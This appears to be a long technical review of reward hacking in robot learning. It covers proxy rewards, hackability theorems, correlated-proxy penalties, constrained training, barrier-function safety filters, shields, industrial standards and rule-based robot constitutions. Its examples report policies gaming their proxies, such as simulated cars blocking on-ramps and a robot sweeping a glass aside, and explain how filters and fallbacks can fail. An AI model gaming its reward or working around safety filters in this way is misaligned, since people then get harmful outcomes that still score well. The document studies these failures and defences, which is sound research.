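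Equivalence still leaves the designer some freedom. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the ranking of policies. Neither does potential shaping, which adds reward when the robot reaches a promising state and subtracts it when the robot leaves. If the amounts are calculated correctly, they add the same constant to every policy's total. The theorem is therefore an argument only against intermediate rewards that change the ranking, not against all intermediate rewards of the kind Popov and colleagues tried for stacking bricks.

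Skalse and colleagues show that the problem persists among policies within any fixed distance of the best possible reward, and among policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic, so it isn't limited to policies that no sensible training method would produce. Suppose the cleaning robot cleans the attic 96% of the time and always cleans the other rooms. If it raises the attic to 98% and lets the kitchen drop to 96%, its proxy reward rises from 1.96 to 1.98, but its true reward falls from 2.96 to 2.94.

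The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't cover a robot with cameras and smoothly moving joints. A neural network of limited size also can't represent every policy, and the set of policies it can learn may contain no open set. This restriction probably offers little protection against hacking. At any setting of the network's weights, one direction of change raises the proxy reward fastest and one raises the true reward fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change to the weights will raise the proxy reward and lower the true one.

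Skalse and colleagues note that a reward for a narrow task such as folding laundry can count as a proxy for everything the household cares about, and by Theorem 1 it is hackable with respect to that larger objective. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion from economics, using Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 proof that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. It also argues that the measured share of quality shrinks towards zero as an AI agent gets more tools, but this claim depends on an axiom about how fast the aspects of quality multiply, so it is less secure than the basic argument.

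### Fixed menus of behaviour

Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies. By the corrected Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, which isn't enough if the set contains just those two, because a proxy can then only match the true order, reverse it or rank the two equally.

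The proof gradually changes the true reward into its own negative. Every strict ranking has to flip along the way, and it passes through a tie before it does. The proxy is the reward at the first tie. In the cleaning example, a designer could start from [1, 1, 1] and lower the kitchen's value. The proxy never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one until the kitchen's value drops below 0, so [1, 1, 0] is the boundary. At −0.1, the attic alone scores 1 while the bedroom and kitchen together score 0.9, which makes the proxy hackable.

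This theorem might apply to a planner that picks from a fixed list of skills, and never at random, if each skill always ran the same way. But it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. To check a candidate for three rooms, the designer has to compare 28 pairs of policies. With 20 yes-or-no decisions, there are about a million policies and 550 billion pairs, and the designer needs to know which policy in each pair is truly better.

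The designer also can't freely choose which distinctions the proxy leaves out. A household might not care whether the attic is clean as long as the other two rooms are. If the reward is a sum over rooms, a proxy that leaves out the attic in that case must give it a value of 0, so cleaning the attic adds no reward even when the other rooms are dirty.

### What a constraint changes

The following consequence for the constraints in premise 3 is an inference from Theorem 1, not a result that Skalse and colleagues state.

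Suppose a rule requires the robot to clean the kitchen at least nine times in ten. The policies that satisfy this rule still include an open set, so the proxy [1, 1, 0] is still hackable. When the proxy reward rises, the attic and bedroom together get more cleaning, so any true loss must come from the kitchen. The rule keeps that loss below a tenth of a room, whereas without it the loss can be almost a whole room.

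An absolute rule can make the proxy [1, 1, 0] unhackable by fixing the part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out. If the robot must always clean the kitchen, every permitted policy earns the same true reward for doing so, and the proxy ranks the permitted policies correctly.

Most absolute rules don't make a proxy unhackable. A ban on entering the bathroom, perhaps enforced by a safety filter that replaces forbidden actions, removes one option at one doorway. This leaves the robot in a smaller environment where it can still vary everything else it does, so Theorem 1 still applies. The proxy remains hackable there unless it is trivial or ranks all the remaining policies correctly.

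To make a proxy unhackable with constraints, a designer has to know everything the proxy omits, and a designer who knew that could have written a better proxy. Limiting the damage takes less knowledge, because the designer only has to identify the outcomes that nobody could accept. This supports a narrower conclusion than that of the five-premise argument. Constraints might justify trusting a robot not to cause certain harms, but they don't justify trusting it to pursue its goals within the limits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a related complaint that reinforcement learning under constraints only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights.

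A designer could also limit how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how many bits a proxy carries about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe. But for any number of bits, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The proof assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and it shows only that a safe level of capability exists.

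### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues themselves say their definition is too strict. A single badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the true loss is a thousandth of a room and training would never encounter the pair. They suggest ignoring losses below some threshold, or weighting each pair by the chance that training encounters it.

The definition is also symmetric, so behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value counts against a proxy just as much as the reverse. Skalse and colleagues see no need to worry about such behaviour when a robot is very unlikely to learn it, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They do worry when the behaviour is simple, because a robot might learn it early in training and lead its developers to trust the proxy, and further training would then replace it with something worse.

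The theorem only concerns what could happen. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) therefore defines reward hacking as an event, which a policy update induces if it raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. So whether training on Robometer counted as reward hacking in the drawer experiments depends on how harmful it is to open the wrong drawer.

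A hackable proxy can also be useful up to a point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that use a single parameter to control how strongly a language model's outputs favour the proxy. Under general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as this parameter increases. If the true reward rises and then falls, the developer should stop at the peak, but finding the peak requires some measurement of the true reward. The theorem covers families of output distributions with one parameter, and training can change a robot's behaviour in far more ways.

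Premise 2 is therefore well supported, at least in the finite settings that the theorem covers, if "rule out" means a guarantee against every possible loss. Better proxies can still help. The simulator's measure of the drawer was presumably also hackable with respect to everything a household wants, but it trained a better policy than Robometer did.

### Proxies that correlate with the truth

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that a reasonable proxy could meet. They observe that designers usually have ordinary behaviour in mind when they choose a proxy. In traffic control, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when humans drive normally. When the researchers trained simulated self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic flow freely but kept drivers on the ramps from ever getting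 to work.

The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy reward is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ without limit. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A correlated proxy is hackable if this happens with an optimal policy for it.

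This leads to a guarantee. Let μ_π be the share of its time that policy π spends on each combination of state and action, and let J now be the average reward per step. The guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, χ² = (sum of μ_π²/μ_base) − 1, which is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows quickly when π does things that were rare under the base policy. If σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy, then

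(J_true(π) − J_true(base))/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(base))/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

After rescaling, the true improvement is at least the proxy improvement minus a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. The penalty is zero if the correlation is perfect.

Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy cleans each room with probability one half, independently, with the same true values [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0] as before. The correlation r is then about 0.82. If training raises the probability of cleaning the attic and the bedroom to 80% each and leaves the kitchen at 50%, the proxy reward rises by 0.6 and χ² is about 0.85. The formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.34, and the actual gain is 0.6. If training instead raises the attic and the bedroom only to 60% and the robot stops cleaning the kitchen, the proxy reward still rises by 0.2, but χ² is about 1.16. The bound is then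 −0.36, which does not guarantee a gain, and the true reward falls by 0.3.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². They tested it in five simulated settings, and the table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
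| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The tomato-watering robot moves around a small grid, and its proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the plants look watered. In every setting, optimising the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy, and the penalty prevented this. With the penalty, the gain over the base policy was large for glucose control and small for the pandemic. These results use the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer who couldn't measure the true reward would have had trouble picking.

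The usual penalty in chatbot training compares the probabilities of individual actions, which can be misleading over a long task. One glucose controller gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty compares the situations the policies end up in, so it would register the drift.

The guarantee has limits that matter for robots. It is uninformative about a policy that does something the base policy never did. Laidlaw and colleagues also constructed cases where a policy could improve on the base policy under both rewards, but the bound never rises above zero. And if the base policy already misbehaves fairly often, as the drawer-opening arm did, more of the same misbehaviour is fairly familiar and draws only a modest penalty.

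Later work builds on this definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, so that the policy doesn't depend on any single proxy's errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense, because an optimal policy for such a reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

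### Low error and bad behaviour

A reward model that makes few errors on its training data will usually correlate with the true reward on behaviour like that in the data. But Fluri and colleagues (2025) argue that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward earned by a policy trained on the model.

Suppose 1% of the training videos show a robot sweeping a glass off a cabinet to reach a drawer faster. A reward model scores these videos 1 point too high and the rest correctly, so its average error is only 0.01. If the extra point makes them the highest-scoring videos, the policy that maximises the reward will sweep the glass away every time. The average error is small because the behaviour is rare in the data, but the regret depends on how often the trained policy chooses it.

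*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a reward model with the lowest possible training loss can fail badly. In its three-state example, the learned reward for each state combines the state's own reward with the value of the later rewards it leads to. The policy that maximises the learned reward therefore treats a state that is useful for reaching reward as an end in itself. With the example's two parameters set to ε = 0.1 and M = 10, the best policy earns an average of 0.75 per step, while the policy trained on the learned reward earns −1.

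### A correct reward in an imperfect simulator

A perfect reward function is not enough to make the objective unhackable for a robot that practises in simulation, because the simulator also affects which policy scores highest. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models of an environment exploitable if, with the same reward, one policy scores higher than another under the first model and lower under the second. As a counterpart to Theorem 1, it proves that if the set of policies contains an open set, a simulator is exploitable unless it is trivial or ranks all the policies as the real world does. Theorem 2 has no counterpart, since for some tasks and finite sets of policies the only useful unexploitable simulators are those that rank the policies correctly.

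The same work also gives a weaker guarantee, which disregards any pair of policies unless both models disagree about it by more than a tolerance ε. Let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome of a single action. No disagreement exceeds the tolerance as long as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

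H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends H only to 101 steps. A horizon of 1,000 steps needs a δ of about one in a million. If the designer accepts disagreements of up to 100 points out of a possible 1,000, δ can rise to about one in 9,000.

Physics simulators do badly by this measure. If a simulator without randomness puts a cup one millimetre from where the real cup would end up, the two outcomes are different, so δ takes its maximum value of 1. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε steps, even though a millimetre may not matter to the task.

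## Constraints on motion

According to premise 3, designers can state constraints that exclude the serious harms. The premise is easiest to defend for harms that can be described in physical terms, such as a robot's arm hitting someone. Distance, speed and force are measurable, so a designer can limit them without defining harm. How much protection these limits give depends on how engineers impose them.

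### A penalty, an average and a hard limit

Suppose a robot carrying laundry meets someone standing in a hallway. It can squeeze past in 30 seconds, with a 1% chance of bumping the person, or take a 40-second detour with no risk. The reward is −1 per second.

The simplest deterrent is to subtract a penalty P for each bump. Squeezing past then earns −30 − 0.01P on average and the detour earns −40, so training favours the detour only if P exceeds 1,000. With P = 2,000, squeezing past earns −50 and the robot takes the detour. But in a home where the detour takes 55 seconds, squeezing past earns more again. A reward-maximising policy will risk a bump whenever the time saved outweighs the expected penalty.

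A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the cost separate from the reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ b,

where c_t is the cost at step t and b is a budget. Let each bump cost 1 and let b be 0.005 per trip. The best policy then squeezes past on half its trips, which uses up the budget exactly. A longer detour no longer leads to more bumps, but a household with ten such trips a day would still see one about every three weeks.

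Requiring the average number of bumps per trip to be zero would be stricter. The number of bumps can't be negative, so an average of zero means that bumps have no chance of happening. But training can only estimate that average from a limited number of trips. After 1,000 trips without a bump, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

A hard limit applies at every moment. For example, if a robot must stay at least half a metre from a person, it must not squeeze past them in a narrow hallway, however long the detour is. Because training can only make violations rare, another component has to enforce the limit while the robot runs.

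### Constrained training

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applies the CMDP approach to a simulated household robot that drives around and picks things up. Each violation adds 1 to the cost. Violations include getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, disturbing fragile items and touching dangerous equipment. Training subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, which is in effect a penalty, and sets its size automatically by raising λ while the average cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise.

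The table compares this with training on task success alone and training with a penalty in the reward. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost of violations per attempt.

| Task | Success only | Penalty in the reward | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

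The penalty did not improve safety on the second task and reduced successes on the third by a quarter. Constrained training did better on every measure. But its budget was 20% of the cost that success-only training had settled at. For the third task, that is roughly 8.7, so a policy that averages eight violations per attempt satisfies the constraint.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those in training. When the researchers changed the colours in the scenes, the average costs rose to 3.1, 1.8 and 15.3, which would exceed the budget on all three tasks. They also tested the trained policy on a physical two-armed robot, but reported the test in videos, without violation rates.

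Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that this kind of training enforces safety only in expectation. They instead train a network to estimate the worst moment ahead. If ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, negative during a violation, the network estimates

V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over t of γ^t ℓ(s_t).

If V(s) is negative, every policy starting from state s eventually breaks the constraint, even if the constraint still holds in s. The policy is trained only to maximize the task reward in states where the network classifies its action as safe, and only to recover in all other states.

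Tayal and Nambi count an attempt as a success only if the robot violates no constraint. By this standard, SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of attempts at a simulated find-and-pick-up task, and their own method succeeded in 49%. Their method still averaged a cost of 5.5 per attempt on this task, because the network's estimates contain errors and no filter checks the policy while it is running.

*SafeDojo* (2026) moves constrained training into a learned video model that predicts progress and collision risk. This lets the robot learn from predicted collisions, but the constraint is only as reliable as the model's predictions.

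### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a hard limit into a condition on the robot's next movement. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, define safety as keeping the robot's state x inside a set. The designer chooses a function h so that the safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0, and requires that

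dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach. At the edge itself, h is zero and may not fall at all. A robot that starts inside the set and always meets the condition therefore stays inside, a property called forward invariance.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) gives a version for robots that act in discrete steps, in which the next value of h must be at least (1 − γ) times the current value. With γ = 0.1, a single step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin.

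The safety filter takes the action u_policy that the policy proposes and finds the action u that

minimises ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If the proposed action meets the condition, the filter does not change it. Suppose a gripper is 2 cm outside the margin around a vase and α is 10 per second. The gripper may then approach the margin at no more than 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.5 m/s towards the vase and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach to 0.2 m/s and keeps the sideways motion.

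Here the robot controls its speed directly. A heavy robot controls its acceleration instead, so distance alone no longer works as h. Distance changes at a rate set by the robot's current speed, which the acceleration it chooses now hasn't yet affected, so no choice of action can make the condition hold at that instant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this problem and points to barrier functions that include the missing quantities. For a moving robot, that means including its stopping distance.

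### A robot that has to stop

A robot travels at v = 2 m/s towards a person who is standing still, and it can brake at a = 2 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 1 m to stop. With a margin of 0.5 m, it must start full braking when the person is 1.5 m away. If d is the distance to the person, the barrier function is

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a).

Writing u for the acceleration, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), and the barrier condition becomes

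u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

At 1.5 m, h is 0 and the condition requires u ≤ −2, which is full braking. The constant α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 1 per second, the robot may not accelerate once it is within 3.5 m, and it brakes gradually from there. With α = 10, the filter does not intervene until 1.7 m. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this adjustability with filters that typically intervene only at the edge of the safe set.

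The mathematics guarantees a stop half a metre short of the person if the sensor, the brakes and the person all behave as assumed. If the sensor reads 0.3 m too far, the robot starts full braking at a true distance of 1.2 m and stops 0.2 m from the person. If the sensor is right but a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 m to stop and has 1.5 m. Then v² = 2² − 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 1, so it hits the person at 1 m/s. With both errors, it hits them at about 1.3 m/s. On a dry floor with a perfect sensor, a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s would meet it after 0.63 seconds of braking, while it was still moving at 0.73 m/s.

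A designer can allow for such errors if their size is known. With up to 0.3 m of sensor error and braking as weak as 1 m/s², the robot must start braking at 0.5 + 0.3 + 2 = 2.8 m. It must also move more slowly near people. At a distance of 1 m, its speed limit falls from 1.4 m/s under the original assumptions to 0.63 m/s under the cautious ones. The designer must also correctly predict how weak the braking will be on the worst floor the robot will ever cross.

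If the robot discovers the wet floor only when it starts to brake, h drops from 0 to −1, and the condition requires more braking than the floor can provide, so no permitted action is left. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check in advance whether safety and actuator limits can conflict in this way, for systems with linear dynamics. Without such a check, the designer has to decide what the robot does when the filter finds no permitted action. The robot-arm filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) logs the failure and lets the policy's original action go ahead unfiltered.

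### Shields and fallback controllers

A shield plays the same role for a robot that chooses among discrete actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate one automatically from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. The shield blocks actions that would break the rule or make a later violation unavoidable.

Suppose a robot cannot stop once it has started down a ramp, and it must never reach the bottom while somebody is there. The shield has to block the first step onto the ramp whenever a person could be at the bottom when the robot arrives, even though that step breaks no rule. The shield needs a model of the ramp and of where people might go, but it doesn't need to know how the policy works. The same work describes the need for an approximate model as the method's main drawback.

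Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control software in the 1990s, replaces the whole controller instead of correcting single actions. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a switch transfers control to a simple, well-understood one before the machine reaches a state it can't recover from. In the braking example, the simple controller applies the brakes. If the switch checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel 0.2 m between checks, so the switch has to act at 1.7 m instead of 1.5 m.

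With Simplex, engineers have to prove properties of only the fallback and the switch, so the neural network can remain opaque. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal divides the work in the same way. Simplex works only if a safe fallback exists and the switch receives accurate information.

### Filters on vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to π0.5, an earlier model from the makers of the laundry robot. At the start of a task, a vision-language model identifies the single most important obstacle from the instruction and the scene. An object detector and depth cameras locate the obstacle, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h measures the gap between the two. The filter checks 20 commands per second, each in about a third of a millisecond.

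Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never touch the obstacle if the ellipsoid representing each one fully encloses it. In their simulated tests, 31% of filtered runs still included a collision. They attribute the collisions to wrongly identified obstacles, poor localisation, and the removal of outlying depth points, which can make an obstacle look smaller than it is. Other parts of the arm, which the filter didn't cover, also caused some collisions. These collisions don't contradict the theorem, because its conditions did not hold in those runs.

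Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter covers more of the arm, with five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks a hazard as it moves. The filter assumes that the hazard stays at the same height and doesn't rotate much. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. It builds h from a map of occupied space by solving Poisson's equation, with h fixed at zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in the free space between them. The guarantee depends on the cameras never underestimating an obstacle's size.

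*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a small hardware trial in which the shield depended only on a laser distance sensor. Errors in the robot's estimate of its own position made it fail tasks but did not affect the shield.

| Filter | Test | Runs with a collision, without → with filter | Task success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Simulation, fixed obstacles | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
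| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulation, fixed obstacles | 76.9% → 8.8% | Higher with the filter |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Simulation, mostly moving hazards | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Physical arm, 16 runs each | 11 of 16 → 3 of 16 | Not compared here |
| *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* | Physical robot, 18 runs | 27.8% → 0% | 61.1% → 61.1% |

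The filters clearly help. They often reduce task success only slightly and sometimes raise it, because an unfiltered arm may knock over an obstacle that then hides the target object. The hardware trials are too small to establish a low collision rate, though, since zero collisions in 18 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a physical Franka arm, with people and moving obstacles in its way.

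Most of the remaining weakness seems to lie in perception. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters that received the exact state of a scene with filters that worked from camera images and language. The exact-state filters preserved safety and task success more reliably. The image-based filters still had high collision rates on two tasks.

### What a policy does under a filter

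A filter doesn't change the policy's goal. If the shortest route to a cup runs through a vase, the policy keeps proposing that route, the filter keeps removing the part that leads into the vase, and the gripper slides along the edge of the safe set, where small errors in the vase's estimated position matter most. Constrained training similarly tends to produce policies that use everything the limit allows, as in the hallway example, where the best policy used its entire budget.

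A robot can also get stuck. If the cup is directly behind the vase and the policy outputs only straight-ahead motion, the filter may cancel all of it, leaving no sideways motion to move the gripper around the vase. The arm can then stand still indefinitely without violating the constraint. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises these unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and unbounded paths.

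Even when the robot gets round the obstacle, it may end up in a position unlike those in its training data. Hu and colleagues found that their filter sometimes pushed the arm higher than it had usually been in the training data, and the policy then behaved erratically and failed to return to the task. This may help explain why success on their longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% although the overall average rose. Wilkinson and colleagues try to limit the problem by treating the policy's output as a path to follow instead of filtering each command in isolation. After a detour, their controller steers the robot back towards the path.

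*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a barrier filter as a teacher. The developers record the filter's corrections without carrying them out, train the policy on them, and then deploy it without a filter. A policy trained this way may propose fewer dangerous movements, but nothing checks its actions at run time.

### Harms the constraint omits

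A robot that never hits the designated obstacle can still spill hot tea. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, checked simulated runs against eight kinds of limit, including these:

- contact force above 200 newtons;
- moving an object unrelated to the task by more than 5 mm;
- tilting a held object by more than 15° while carrying it;
- letting a held object slip by 2 cm.

Fifteen of the tested tabletop policies completed over 90% of their tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In a kitchen simulation, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke a limit. The thresholds are stand-ins, partly borrowed from safety standards, and a run that moves a salt shaker by 6 mm counts as unsafe. Still, the result shows how much a measure of task success can miss. A filter that only keeps the arm away from one object would leave most of these limits unenforced.

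More limits can be added, but some apply only to certain tasks. A robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack, so Fan and colleagues switch off the tilt limit for that task. Hu and colleagues note that a filter that treats objects the robot needs as obstacles can stop the robot from working. The inequality is exact, but its inputs depend on what things are and what they are for, so someone or something has to decide which object counts as a hazard and which limits apply. In AEGIS, a vision-language model identifies the hazard.

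Premise 3 therefore holds in a limited form for physical harms. A designer can state exactly that an arm must not enter a given region or exceed a given force, but a list of such statements may not cover the serious harms. Fan and colleagues say that their own list leaves out heat, actual spills and closeness to people.

### Separation in industrial standards

Factories have long dealt with the braking problem by keeping people and robots apart. ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with people, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

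Under one method in that specification, speed and separation monitoring, the robot must keep far enough away to stop before a person can reach it. The required distance is a sum:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot travels before its brakes engage, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the point where the sensor detects the person, and the two Z terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

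Suppose the robot in the braking example has a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed engineers usually assume. The person can cover 1.76 m while the robot reacts and brakes. The robot travels 0.2 m before braking and 1 m during it, and the sensor error adds 0.3 m. The total is about 3.3 m before any allowance for reach, more than twice the 1.5 m that was enough for a motionless person and perfect equipment. Planning for the wet floor as well raises the total to about 5.9 m. A factory can clear that much space around a machine, but most kitchens are too short to allow it.

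The specification's other main method, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but keeps the contact gentle enough not to injure them. A robot that works within arm's reach of people will usually need something like it.

### Why a humanoid has no simple safe stop

All these methods assume that stopping makes a robot safe. When an arm bolted to the floor loses power, brakes lock its joints and it stays where it is, but a balancing robot falls over. If a 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, the fall releases about 410 joules, compared with the 30 joules carried by a robot of the same weight that hits somebody at 1 m/s, as in the wet-floor example.

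A humanoid can't just freeze mid-stride with the power on, either. In a simple model of balance, a robot walking at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor has to place a foot about 0.3 m ahead of that centre to come to rest. If a child is sitting there, the limit on distance conflicts with the need to stay upright, and a barrier filter may have no permitted action. The fallback controller in a Simplex design would have to keep the robot balanced while it stopped or lowered itself to the ground, which is much harder to get right than applying a brake. In a robot such as Figure's household humanoid, the balance controller is itself a learned network.

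According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, on the website of the British trade association MTA, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and no existing standard covered industrial robots that balance actively. The new standard is meant for machines that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. Development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change.

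ISO 25785-1 covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For mobile robots used elsewhere, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. Even once published, ISO 25785-1 would not cover a humanoid that folds towels in a home, such as Figure's robot or 1X's NEO.

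## Rules written in words

Putting a soft toy on a hot stove is dangerous because of what the two objects are, even if the robot touches nobody and exceeds no force limit. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints of this kind, which nobody could list in full. They include not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy and not pointing a knife at a person. Premise 3, that designers can state constraints that exclude the serious harms, is weakest here because such constraints are most naturally stated in ordinary language.

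### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

In the story, a robot called Speedy is sent to collect a material that people on Mercury need, and meets danger at the source. The Second Law (obey orders) outranks the Third (protect yourself), so Speedy should carry on. But in Asimov's robots, each law's pull can vary in strength. Speedy's order was given casually, which weakens the Second Law, and its manufacturer gave it an unusually strong drive to protect itself, which strengthens the Third. At a certain distance from the danger the two balance, and Speedy runs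 in circles there until a man puts himself in danger and the First Law overrides both. The laws are written as a strict ranking, but the robot trades them off against each other. Similarly, a penalty for bumping people is weaker than a hard limit on distance, because a robot can trade the penalty off against other goals.

Roboticists raised a more basic objection in 2009, saying they could not build the laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A programmer would have needed a test for "injure" that a computer could run on camera images.

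Language models made it possible to use rules written in English directly. A developer puts the rules at the start of the model's prompt, describes or shows the scene, and asks whether an instruction would break them. Google did this in 2024 with a "robot constitution", a list of rules written by people for the model that chose its robots' tasks. According to The Independent's *Google reveals plan to try and stop robots from killing humans*, the rules excluded every task involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Google also kept a limit on force and a human supervisor who could switch the robots off. Such broad bans are fairly easy to apply, but they would prevent a household robot from loading a dishwasher.

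An English rule is still not the kind of specification that premise 4 requires. The model's answer is a prediction, and two models can interpret the same rule differently. Some have proposed storing the rules on a blockchain, which would protect their wording but leave their meaning open to interpretation.

### Generating scenes and rules

Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted rules that come from concrete situations instead of general principles. They also needed test questions about dangerous scenes that nobody could safely stage. One process produces both:

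1. It starts from a harmless picture of a home or office, taken by a mobile robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. A vision-language model proposes a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edits the picture.
3. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new picture. For each context it writes instructions with good, neutral and bad consequences.
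4. In the same pass, it writes rules that would prevent the bad ones.

Context matters because the same action can be right for one robot and wrong for another. A demolition robot may reasonably pick up a chainsaw to cut a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the table should not. One edited picture led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". To build a constitution, the software goes through a long list of such rules and adds a rule only if the text doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.

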